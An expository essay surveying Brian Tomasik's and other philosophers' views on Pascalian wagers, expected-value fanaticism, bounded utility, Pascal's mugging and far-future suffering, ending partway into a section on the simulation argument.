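# Brian Tomasik on Pascalian wagers and the reduction of suffering

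## What a Pascalian wager is and why it matters for reducing suffering

A Pascalian wager is a choice to act on an unlikely hypothesis because the stakes would be vast if it were true. Suppose a donor who wants to reduce suffering can pay for only one of two projects. The first will certainly spare 1,000 animals a painful death. The second has a one-in-a-trillion chance of sparing 10^20 animals the same death, and otherwise achieves nothing. Many people would choose the first, but a donor who multiplies the number of deaths by the probability of preventing them will choose the second. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and animal welfare, has asked in several essays how far an altruist should rely on this calculation.

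An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers often speak of expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, Tomasik (2007) imagines a rescuer who can either save one kitten stuck in a tree for certain or take a 50-50 chance of saving three, with none saved if the attempt fails. If saving *n* kittens is *n* times as good as saving one, the sure rescue has an expected value of 1 × 1 = 1. The gamble has an expected value of (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5, so the rescuer should gamble.

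The same calculation for the donor gives 1,000 for the safe project and 10^−12 × 10^20 = 10^8 for the long shot, which is 100,000 times as much. But the kittens' rescuer succeeds half the time, while the donor will in all likelihood spend the money for nothing and leave 1,000 animals to die in pain.

### Pascal's original wager

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who left the argument among the unfinished notes of his *Pensées*. He argued that belief in God is the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three arguments in the passage. Pascal first says that someone who wagers for God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. He then imagines an opponent who worries about staking too much, since a religious life requires sacrifices. Pascal replies that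 if God's existence were an even chance, it would be sensible to stake one life to win three, and the prize here is an eternity of happy life.

The last argument, the one that usually carries the name, does without the even odds. Let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be any finite numbers:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
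|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected value of wagering for God is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁), which is infinite, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. This holds for any *p* that is above zero and not infinitely small. On this reasoning, someone who gives God's existence one chance in a trillion has the same infinite incentive as someone who gives it one chance in two.

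The infinite reward gives the argument its force and its best-known difficulties. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way, and if every possible god offers an infinite reward, a person cannot choose among them by expected value alone. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson describe another problem in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright, and the same is true of a plan to wager for God only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Pascal's premises therefore do not show that anyone must wager for God directly.

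Infinite rewards also violate continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. If an agent prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing that the agent values at exactly a dollar. With an infinite reward, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation, however slim, is worth more than the dollar.

A very large finite reward avoids these technical problems and keeps most of the argument's force. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence. A finite reward big enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else too.

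### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, devised a thought experiment with only finite stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall. The stranger's number has one more caret. By comparison, the known universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

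Yudkowsky aimed the example at Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that assigns a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The stranger's story has a tiny probability because its program must be long enough to describe a simulated world and an outsider with power over it. But a short program can produce an enormous number, so the stranger can raise the stakes almost without limit while adding very little to *K*. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

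He thought the finite version was harder to dismiss than Pascal's. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so those offered by rival gods can cancel out. Finite expected values cancel only if they match exactly, and here the slightest mismatch, multiplied by 3^^^^3, will settle the decision. One reader of the post asked why paying should make the deaths any less likely, since the stranger might kill the people anyway or spare them for free. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, which is enough when the stakes are this large.

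Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he offered no solution. A person would dismiss the stranger, but he worried that an AI that calculated strictly in this way would have no reason to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009, replacing the threat with a promise and using numbers that are easier to follow. As Hájek and Jackson relate it, a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the offer is genuine. His expected gain is therefore 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days, while the wallet's contents are worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

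### Wagers with no mugger

Hájek and Jackson then consider a case without a mugger. Any stranger in a stadium has some tiny probability of repaying the gift of a wallet with an astronomical reward, so offering the wallet seems to have positive expected value. But the stranger might also punish the gift with many days of misery. Once we count every such possibility, it is hard to tell whether the expected value is positive or negative.

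In the wagers that concern altruists, the stakes come from reasoning about, for example, how many beings might live over the next billions of years or which physical systems can suffer. Tomasik discusses the most prominent case, which he calls far-future fanaticism, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). This is the view, held by some altruists, that effects on the far future make short-term effects negligible. He describes it as "a pretty mild form of (mugger-less) Pascal's mugging" because its factual claims are vastly more probable than a mugger's. He adds that Pascal's mugging comes in degrees and that lessons from one instance should carry over to others.

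The victim of a Pascalian mugging has two easy reasons to refuse to pay. The mugger stands to profit from a lie, and, as one reader of Yudkowsky's post noted, anyone who pays when threatened with a big enough number will soon face more threats. Neither reason applies to a good-faith calculation about the size of the future, which involves no mugger. A person who rejects its conclusion has to dispute the probability, the value at stake or the rule that combines them.

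### Fanaticism, bounded utility and small-probability discounting

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability, however small, there is some larger good that would be better to have at that probability. It follows from maximizing expected value if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Given a sure good of value *x* and a probability *p*, the gamble is better whenever the prize is worth more than *x*/*p*. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donation that will certainly save 1,000 people from malaria. A fanatic must accept that a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving some finite number of lives, perhaps a billion, would be better than the donation. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) frames the choice as one between saving one life for certain and a tiny probability of trillions of blissful lives. For someone who aims to reduce suffering, the good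 in both options is the suffering prevented.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, includes bounded utility and small-probability discounting among the alternatives.

Bounded utility is a measure of value with a finite ceiling and floor, so adding more good or harm eventually changes the total very little. If no outcome can be worth more than some number *B*, a gamble with probability *p* can never be worth more than *p* × *B*, and a small enough *p* makes it worse than a modest guaranteed benefit. Yudkowsky's mugging requires only unbounded utility, meaning that no finite number caps the value of all outcomes, though each outcome's value may be finite.

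Small-probability discounting means treating outcomes below some probability threshold as impossible. Under a threshold of one in a billion, the donor would ignore the long shot whether it might save 10^20 animals or 10^200. Hájek and Jackson trace the idea to Cournot's principle that an event of very small probability will not happen.

Philosophers dispute all three positions, and the arguments turn on what else a person must give up in order to hold each of them.

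### Tomasik's outlook

Tomasik publishes most of his work on his website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, which he started in 2006. According to his biography, *Brian Tomasik*, he graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, until 2013. That year he also co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that looks for ways to reduce suffering in the far future and was originally named the Foundational Research Institute.

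Tomasik's outlook belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. He is a negative utilitarian, which means he judges an action mainly by how much suffering it prevents or causes. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he describes his values as a moral parliament, a model in which each moral view gets influence in proportion to its credibility. He gives 90% of its altruistic portion to negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering, and the remaining 10% to other things that agents care about, such as happiness, friendship and knowledge. He leans toward a threshold view, on which small everyday pains do not really matter and no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme pain, though extreme pains can still be compared with one another. Tomasik (2013) says in *Three types of negative utilitarianism* that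 he does not know which of the three he accepts, and that all of them lead to roughly the same practical conclusions.

Pascalian wagers matter especially to Tomasik because he adds up suffering across individuals. If agony in two beings is twice as bad as in one, then agony in 10^20 beings is 10^20 times as bad, and in his view happiness elsewhere can't make up for it. Many altruists want to secure an enormous future population for the sake of its happiness, but Tomasik expects such a population to contain an enormous amount of suffering as well. He puts a 72% probability on space colonization by human-inspired civilization causing more suffering than it prevents.

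He is also unusually willing to count beings that most people ignore. As a rough guide, he takes the badness of an animal's suffering to rise with its number of neurons, *N*, in proportion to *N*^(2/5). By that measure, a human's suffering is about 11 times as bad as comparable suffering in a rat and about 240 times as bad as in a fruit fly. Insects outnumber humans by much more than these ratios, so as a group they can outweigh humans. His intuitions about the exponent shift a good deal, and he sometimes weights animals by *N* itself, partly to keep tiny invertebrates from outweighing all other animals. In *Frequently asked questions*, he says that killing characters in video games is bad to an extremely small but nonzero degree, and suggests that the death of one bacterium might be a bigger tragedy than the slaughter of hundreds of video game soldiers. He regards both harms as negligible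 in practice. But a weight that is negligible for one being can add up across enough of them, so refusing to set any weight to exactly zero allows wagers on very strange sufferers.

In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik calls summing suffering over separate parts of a system ultimately misguided, because the universe is one whole, but says he has no better replacement than a modified sum that also counts the larger systems the parts form. He also does not know how he would answer the "torture vs. dust specks" dilemma, which asks whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an immense number of people. If the threshold view is right that trivial pains never add up to an extreme one, a wager about countless trivial pains is no longer compelling, but a wager about countless cases of torture is unaffected.

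### The essays

Tomasik sets out his position on Pascalian wagers across several essays that he wrote and revised between 2007 and 2018. *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (fall 2007, last revised April 7, 2016) defends the basic rule of maximizing expected value. *Should We Believe in Infinity?* (December 15, 2014, last revised October 26, 2018) discusses, among other things, whether an altruist should act as if the universe were infinite. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (June 13, 2016, last revised March 15, 2018) grew out of ideas from 2013 and 2014.

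*Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* belongs with these three because it extends his concern for numerous and strange sufferers to subatomic particles. Tomasik edits his essays piecemeal, so a page with a late revision date can still contain older opinions alongside newer ones. His view of the far future did change. He writes that he probably held something like far-future fanaticism from about 2006 to about 2013.

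## Should a tiny chance of preventing vast suffering count in full?

### The island and the vote

In *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, Tomasik starts with a choice in which neither the odds nor the stakes are extreme. A disease has infected all 20,000 inhabitants of an island and will kill them within three days. No cure exists, but a medical team has $10,000 to spend on painkillers. SureRelieve costs $2.04 a dose and always works. CheapRelieve costs $1 a dose and works half the time, independently for each dose.

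The money will buy about 4,900 doses of SureRelieve, which will relieve 4,900 people for certain, or 10,000 doses of CheapRelieve, which will relieve 5,000 people on average. The standard deviation for CheapRelieve is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50 people. A result of 4,900 is two standard deviations below the average, so CheapRelieve has only about a 2.3% chance of helping fewer people than SureRelieve.

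Tomasik first asks how the islanders would vote if nobody yet knew who would receive the doses. Let *N* be the number of people who will suffer without help, and let *T* be the number who get effective help, picked at random from the *N*. If *T* turns out to be *t*, each person's chance of being among them is *t*/*N*. Averaging over every possible value of *T* gives

P(helped) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *t*/*N* = E(*T*)/*N*,

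where E(*T*) is the expected value of *T*. A person's chance of relief therefore depends only on the average number helped, however widely the actual number may vary. SureRelieve gives each islander a 24.5% chance and CheapRelieve a 25% chance, so islanders who want the best chance of relief will vote for CheapRelieve. Tomasik concedes that real people might not, since many dislike gambles whose odds seem unclear.

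The vote also works only when everyone would gain the same benefit. A one-in-two chance of avoiding a cold is not better than a one-in-three chance of avoiding malaria. To compare the two, the voters would need to weight each benefit and maximize their own expected utility, and Tomasik admits that assuming they would do so begs the question.

### The long run

The usual argument for maximizing expected value relies on the law of large numbers. Over enough independent trials, such as ten thousand separate doses, the average result will almost certainly be very close to the expected value, so a policy of maximizing expected value will almost certainly produce the most good.

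Tomasik sees no reason to split the budget between the two drugs, as a cautious director might, because if some CheapRelieve is better than none, more is better still. Spending $5,000 on each drug would relieve 2,450 people for certain and 4,950 on average, but he calculates that this plan has only a 21% chance of helping more people than spending everything on CheapRelieve. With trillions of patients, CheapRelieve alone would be practically certain to help more people.

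He applies the same reasoning to a late donation of $51, which would buy 25 certain treatments or 51 uncertain ones that help 25.5 people on average. He puts the chance that the uncertain ones help fewer people at 44%, which looks much riskier than before. But the $51 is part of the larger budget, and a director who had started with $10,051 would have spent it all on CheapRelieve.

### The Red Button

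Some choices are not part of any larger series. Tomasik imagines that you are the only sentient being in the universe. At 5 p.m. tomorrow, two million people will come into existence, suffer brutal torture for an hour and vanish, and no sentient being will ever exist again. You can press one of two buttons. The Red Button has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing all two million people, and the Blue Button will certainly spare exactly one. The expected number spared is two for Red and one for Blue.

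If the victims could vote in advance, they would choose Red, which doubles each person's chance from one in two million to one in a million. Tomasik thinks a more complicated example could rule out this vote as well. In that case he would accept the expected-value rule as an axiom, because he finds the possible good too great to pass up.

The first comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If a quantum event decides whether the Red Button works, then pressing it saves two million people in a small fraction of branches. Tomasik admits two limits. First, we have to weight branches by the Born rule, the formula that gives quantum probabilities, rather than just count them. He cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves's conclusion that decision theory may have to take those weights as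 a basic assumption, which leads back to the original question of why anyone should weight outcomes by probability. Second, the argument covers only physical chance, whereas most uncertainty about the future is ignorance, including ignorance about whether the many-worlds interpretation is true.

His other argument is rule-utilitarian. If everyone who faced such a choice took the option with the highest expected value, the total result would very probably be better, so each person should follow the rule they would want others to follow.

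Neither argument helps with uncertainty about logic. Tomasik's example is whether P = NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer is the same in every possible world, so a bet on the wrong answer fails everywhere. He suggests that such errors might balance out among people who bet on different questions.

The vote still applies if the voters use the helper's own probabilities. Suppose the helper gives P = NP a 5% chance. One action will help 100 people if P = NP, and another will help two people if P ≠ NP. The first action then gives each of *N* people a 5/*N* chance of being helped, and the second gives each a 1.9/*N* chance.

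Tomasik ultimately relies on an intuition that the importance of an outcome should scale linearly with its probability. He writes that expected value "just is how much I think the possible outcome matters." This intuition covers all the cases his other arguments miss, but it will not persuade a critic of Pascalian wagers, who doubts that importance scales this way when the probability is tiny.

### How far the arguments reach

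If a million people in separate universes each press a Red Button, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A single success saves two million people, while a million presses of the Blue Button save one million, so the Red policy does better 63% of the time and saves nobody the other 37%. At odds of one in 10^20, someone who had gambled once a second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 0.5% chance of ever succeeding.

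The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people need not maximize expected value, because life is short. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless agents, who together can make the long run of choices that one person cannot. This requires their gambles to be independent. The philosopher Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a stricter version of the long-run argument that does not require anyone to face the same choice twice. He argues that over a long series of different decisions, anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer always to take the option with the higher expected value. But he assumes that the gambles are independent and that no single decision has stakes that far outweigh the rest.

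Pascalian wagers often fail both conditions. Their stakes outweigh everything else by design, and many of them depend on a single fact about the world. For example, if a certain kind of physical system cannot suffer, everyone who spends money to protect it loses the bet together.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) includes a dialogue, "Pascal's Hell", in which the long-run argument favors refusing to gamble. Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Heads will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain. The coin is so biased that even 20 million tosses will almost certainly produce only tails. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous, but a policy of always refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. The same problem arises if heads would instead prevent suffering on other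 planets.

The vote also requires a fixed population. The two million people in the Red Button case will exist whichever button you press, so each has a definite chance of rescue. In Pascal's mugging, the victims exist only if the stranger is telling the truth. If he is lying, the only people to poll are those who would lose their five dollars. Tomasik's theorem divides by *N*, which is the main thing in doubt in a mugging.

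### When expected value is undefined

Tomasik concedes that the long-run argument fails for gambles with infinite expected value, because the law of large numbers no longer guarantees the result. He states his rule only for actions with finite expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that there may be no such actions, even if every possible outcome has finite value.

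He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the result has a value of 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is odd and −2^*n*/*n* when *n* is even. Multiplying each value by its probability, 1/2^*n*, gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Adding the same terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

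Wilkinson thinks the far future may be similar. In his model, civilization spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and life in them may be good or bad on average. If clusters reproduce at least as fast as they die, the probabilities of enormous totals don't shrink fast enough to offset their size. The good outcomes then contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. If the model has any chance of being right, every option has an undefined expected value, and we can't use expected value even to rank two breakfast cereals as equally good. Someone who counted only suffering would avoid the undefined sum but would face infinite expected suffering whatever they did.

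Wilkinson argues that a stronger extension of expected value theory may make these options comparable again. Tomasik's rule, as he states it, would not apply to them.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of ranking gambles has a serious drawback. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

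Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. A person is timid if they refuse one of the trades no matter how large the prize becomes. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

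The same choice arises for years of suffering. A negatively reckless person would rather suffer many years for certain than face an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. A negatively timid person will sometimes accept the risk of vastly more suffering in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for suffering than for happiness, because additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

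### The case for the alternatives

The best argument for bounded utility is that unbounded utility leads to paradoxes of its own. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and saves 2^*n* lives if that takes *n* tosses. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, so a fanatic prefers the game to any result it could produce. Kosonen shows how to exploit this. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for an improved game that always saves one extra life. Once they see the result, they will pay $100 to swap their ticket for one to the ordinary game. Knowing this in advance, they will pay $50 to prevent the swap, although they could have kept their ticket for free by declining every offer. Kosonen also notes that the standard axioms for maximizing expected utility typically require utility to be bounded, so anyone who uses those axioms to defend the rule has to accept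 a bound.

Small-probability discounting fits how most people react to Pascal's mugger, and it doesn't affect ordinary gambles such as CheapRelieve. Its simplest form fails because a person can divide any outcome into finer ones. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

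In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance as the basic decision rule. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Neither a sure rescue of 1,000 animals nor a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 dominates the other, so a donor may choose either under this rule.

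But a donor who cares about the total value in the universe is also uncertain about everything else in it. When that background uncertainty is wide enough, the safe option no longer guarantees any particular total, and an option with higher expected value can become dominant. This happens easily for ordinary gambles but much less easily for extreme long shots, so Tarsney's rule can agree with expected value in everyday cases and still often allow people to refuse a mugger.

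It may offer less protection to someone with Tomasik's views. Wilkinson reports that if the background uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, a large enough long shot will dominate once the curve's scale reaches *v*/*ε*. Here *v* is the value of the sure option and *ε* is the long shot's probability. For the donor, that scale is 1,000/10^−12, or 10^15 animal deaths. Tomasik is unsure how much insects suffer and whether subatomic particles suffer at all, so his uncertainty about the total could easily be wider than that. If it also has heavy enough tails, stochastic dominance will require him to back the long shot.

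### What a bound would mean for suffering

Tomasik does not discuss bounds or probability thresholds in his essay, but two linear assumptions he makes suggest that he rejects them: *n* victims are *n* times as bad as one, and a harm matters in proportion to its probability. Together these imply fanaticism. The first also rules out a floor on how bad the world can be, since enough victims would take the total below any floor.

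Putting a floor on how bad an outcome can be requires giving each additional victim less weight than the last. Suppose the badness of *n* tortures is 10^6 × *n*/(*n* + 10^6), which is close to *n* when *n* is small and never reaches a million. This lets a person refuse a mugger, because even the worst threat has a badness below a million and a minuscule probability.

But in the Red Button case, a floor makes the gamble more attractive. With two million people facing torture, sparing one of them reduces the badness by only about 0.11, while a one-in-a-million chance of sparing everyone is worth about 0.67. Red would still be worth more, at about 0.17, if its odds fell to one in four million. At those odds, however, every victim would have a better chance of being spared with Blue if the one person it spares were chosen at random. Kosonen proves a general version of this result: if individual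 lives add up, bounded theories will sometimes favor an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

The same would happen to the donor with a long shot at saving 10^20 animals. If those animals are otherwise certain to suffer, the world is already almost as bad as the cap allows, so sparing 1,000 others barely counts. To reject the long shot, the donor would need to cap the good that one act can do instead of the badness of the world. Beckstead and Thomas mention the related idea of valuing only the difference one makes, but refer to objections that they think apply to all timid views.

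They also object that a bound makes the value of an action depend on remote events. They argue that wonderful events long ago in distant galaxies cannot make it trivial to greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. With a lower bound on value, terrible events in distant galaxies would have the same effect. This is especially awkward for anyone who already believes that the universe contains an enormous amount of suffering.

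Thresholds have a different problem. Under tail discounting, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one good life. A threshold also doesn't rule out every long shot, because a threshold of 0.00001 still allows a gamble with a probability of 0.000011. If a million people in separate Red Button cases all ignored one-in-a-million chances, they would together give up a 63% chance of saving at least two million people.

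### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

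His main argument starts with someone who rejects fanaticism and judges a tiny chance of a vast good to be no better than a modest sure good. Suppose this person is also uncertain how much value there was in ancient Egypt, which neither option can affect. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, so the person must now prefer it, which makes their choice depend on their beliefs about ancient Egypt.

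Wilkinson then replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilization, about which historians know less. After years of research, the person could learn exactly how much value it contained. Whatever they learned, they would go back to thinking the risky option is no better. They know this before they begin, but they must prefer the risky option until they do the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. A person could avoid the reversal by letting the known value of past events affect the choice, but he considers that worse.

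Fanatics face a similar reversal in the St. Petersburg game. They prefer the improved game to the ordinary one, even though they know they would rather have the ordinary game than any result the improved one could produce. Kosonen therefore argues that a fanatic cannot accept all the principles behind Wilkinson's argument. She adds that we may not learn much about finite gambles from infinite ones. In her 2025 survey, she concludes that the debate is unresolved.

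Beckstead and Thomas argue that a person who is unsure which side is right may still end up reckless if they handle uncertainty about moral theories by maximizing expected utility. Under some plausible conditions, this person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities that the theories assign. If any theory in the sum has unbounded utility, the total is unbounded too, so even a slight credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. The moral parliament that Tomasik uses for his own values does not add up utilities in this way, so a reckless view need not determine its decisions.

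## The far future, Pascal's mugging and the simulation argument

### The case for the far future

The best-known calculations that set small probabilities against enormous stakes concern the far future. If humans or their machines settle other star systems, they could build enough computers to run huge numbers of minds. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik cites Bostrom's estimate that the future of intelligent life from Earth might involve about 10^52 people. He thinks the more persuasive versions of the argument concern a superintelligent AI that would control all this computing power. People alive today might influence its values, and therefore what it does for billions of years.

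Suppose the far future will contain 10^30 times as much sentience as Earth will over the next century or two, with suffering just as common. Someone who reduces that future suffering by one part in 10^20 will prevent as much suffering as ten billion Earths would contain over the same century or two, far more than any short-term project could. The academic paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues similarly that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

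Many people who accept this argument want to prevent human extinction. Tomasik expects space colonization to add to suffering, so he looks instead for ways to make the future less bad. One of his examples is spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, because the simulated animals would suffer. He contrasts this with converting lawns to gravel, which prevents insects from suffering now. But both actions would affect both the present and the far future. Even a fanatic should therefore doubt that one charity is 10^30 times as important as another, since a charity focused on the short term will also change the far future a little.

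### Whether the argument is a mugging

The journalist Dylan Matthews and others have objected that this reasoning resembles Pascal's mugging. Tomasik partly agrees, calling it a mild mugging without a mugger. He accepts that far-future work is less likely to succeed than short-term work, but suggests in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that the two probabilities may differ by only a few factors of ten.

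In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complains that people apply "Pascal's mugging" to any high-stakes appeal that makes them feel mugged, whether or not its probability is low, and says he regrets inventing the term. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because of its low probability, and that high stakes alone are no reason for suspicion. His own puzzle requires numbers like a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100), and he believes ordinary expected-value reasoning can handle anything on the scale of the known universe. He also thinks people who live just before the creation of superintelligent AI should expect to find many opportunities to affect the whole future without relying on tiny probabilities.

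A high risk of disaster is not enough to prove him right. Thornley (2026) distinguishes the probability of an AI catastrophe from the probability that a particular action will prevent it. A catastrophe could be very likely while one person's chance of averting it is minuscule. Thornley still rejects the comparison with a mugging, arguing that an individual's chance of making the difference is not negligible.

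The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes a related case for work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering far beyond anything in known history. Such suffering could come from many sources, including factory farming on a cosmic scale, permanent oppressive regimes and AI systems that trap minds in misery. The danger from factory farming would remain even if digital minds turned out to be impossible. If there were twenty independent routes to such suffering, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 2%. The article adds that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have already caused mass suffering, and that new technology and a larger population could increase its scale.

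The routes may not be independent, since several require a very large future population. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, guesses that s-risks are very unlikely and much less likely than human extinction. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, because 80,000 Hours uses the term for outcomes worse than extinction. It considers some future suffering very likely, potentially on a far larger scale than anything so far. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of such an outcome would be vastly higher than the chance that a mugger is telling the truth. But Thornley's distinction applies here too, because a donor may be unable to reduce even a substantial risk.

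### Many muggers

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, published in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) answer the mugging by pointing to other muggers, much as Diderot answered Pascal's wager by pointing to other gods. In their continuation of Bostrom's story, a passer-by stops Pascal as he reaches for his wallet and asks him to imagine that someone else in the alley will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's promise, so the two possibilities cancel out and paying would only cost him his wallet. Hiller and Hasan add that anyone who could grant such a reward would hardly need Pascal's money, so the demand is evidence against the mugger's story.

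Under this reply, some small probabilities still count. A car journey has a small chance of making the world worse through its emissions and an even smaller chance of making it better. Hiller and Hasan think a driver should count these chances because they are unequal.

Yudkowsky's objection that finite stakes cancel only if they match exactly applies here too. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to give either set of possibilities a higher total value. That is plausible for beings from another dimension, about whom he knows nothing, but less so for the far future, because people have at least some evidence about what their actions will do. Hiller and Hasan accept that their argument covers long-term risks only where the remote possibilities are symmetrical, though they believe some are.

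### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's original post. If a story involves an enormous number of people, we should doubt that their fate depends on us in particular. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

In a world of *N* people, only a few can ever have sole control over what happens to everyone else. A person picked at random therefore has a probability of at most about *k*/*N* of being in that position, where *k* is a small constant. The expected number of people they can help is at most about *N* × *k*/*N* = *k*, so naming a larger number doesn't make the mugger's offer more attractive.

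In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky shows that the leverage penalty can make some truths impossible to believe. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When you refuse, he tears a hole in the sky, through which you can see him sitting at the controls. His claim started with a probability of about one in a googolplex, so you would need roughly 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome those odds, which is more than any human brain can take in. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience.

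The problem extends to science. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data but imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people. You would have to reject the equations because they would give people on Earth too much influence.

Yudkowsky offers a partial fix. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he is lying, the probability of his claim rises from 1/*N* to about 10^9/*N*. The expected number of lives saved is then about a billion, so you should pay even though you still think he is almost certainly lying. The offer's expected value now depends on the strength of the evidence, whatever number he names. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever but could not think of a better rule.

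He also thought the leverage penalty had to be combined with the usual penalty for complex hypotheses. The leverage penalty limits each offer to an expected value of about *k*, but there is a possible offer for every value of *N*, and adding *k* infinitely many times gives infinity.

The leverage penalty does little to weaken the ordinary case for the far future. Yudkowsky supposes that the 100 billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for the fate of 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. You can therefore find out that you are one of them by looking around the room, provided that only people on Earth have experiences like yours. If people in computer simulations of Earth have the same experiences, you can't tell by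 looking around whether you are on the real one.

### Tomasik's simulation argument

An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation that an advanced civilization runs of a period such as the present. If advanced civilizations run many of them, most people who think they live on Earth before space colonization are in simulations. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik uses this possibility to get a result similar to Hanson's without a special rule about probability.

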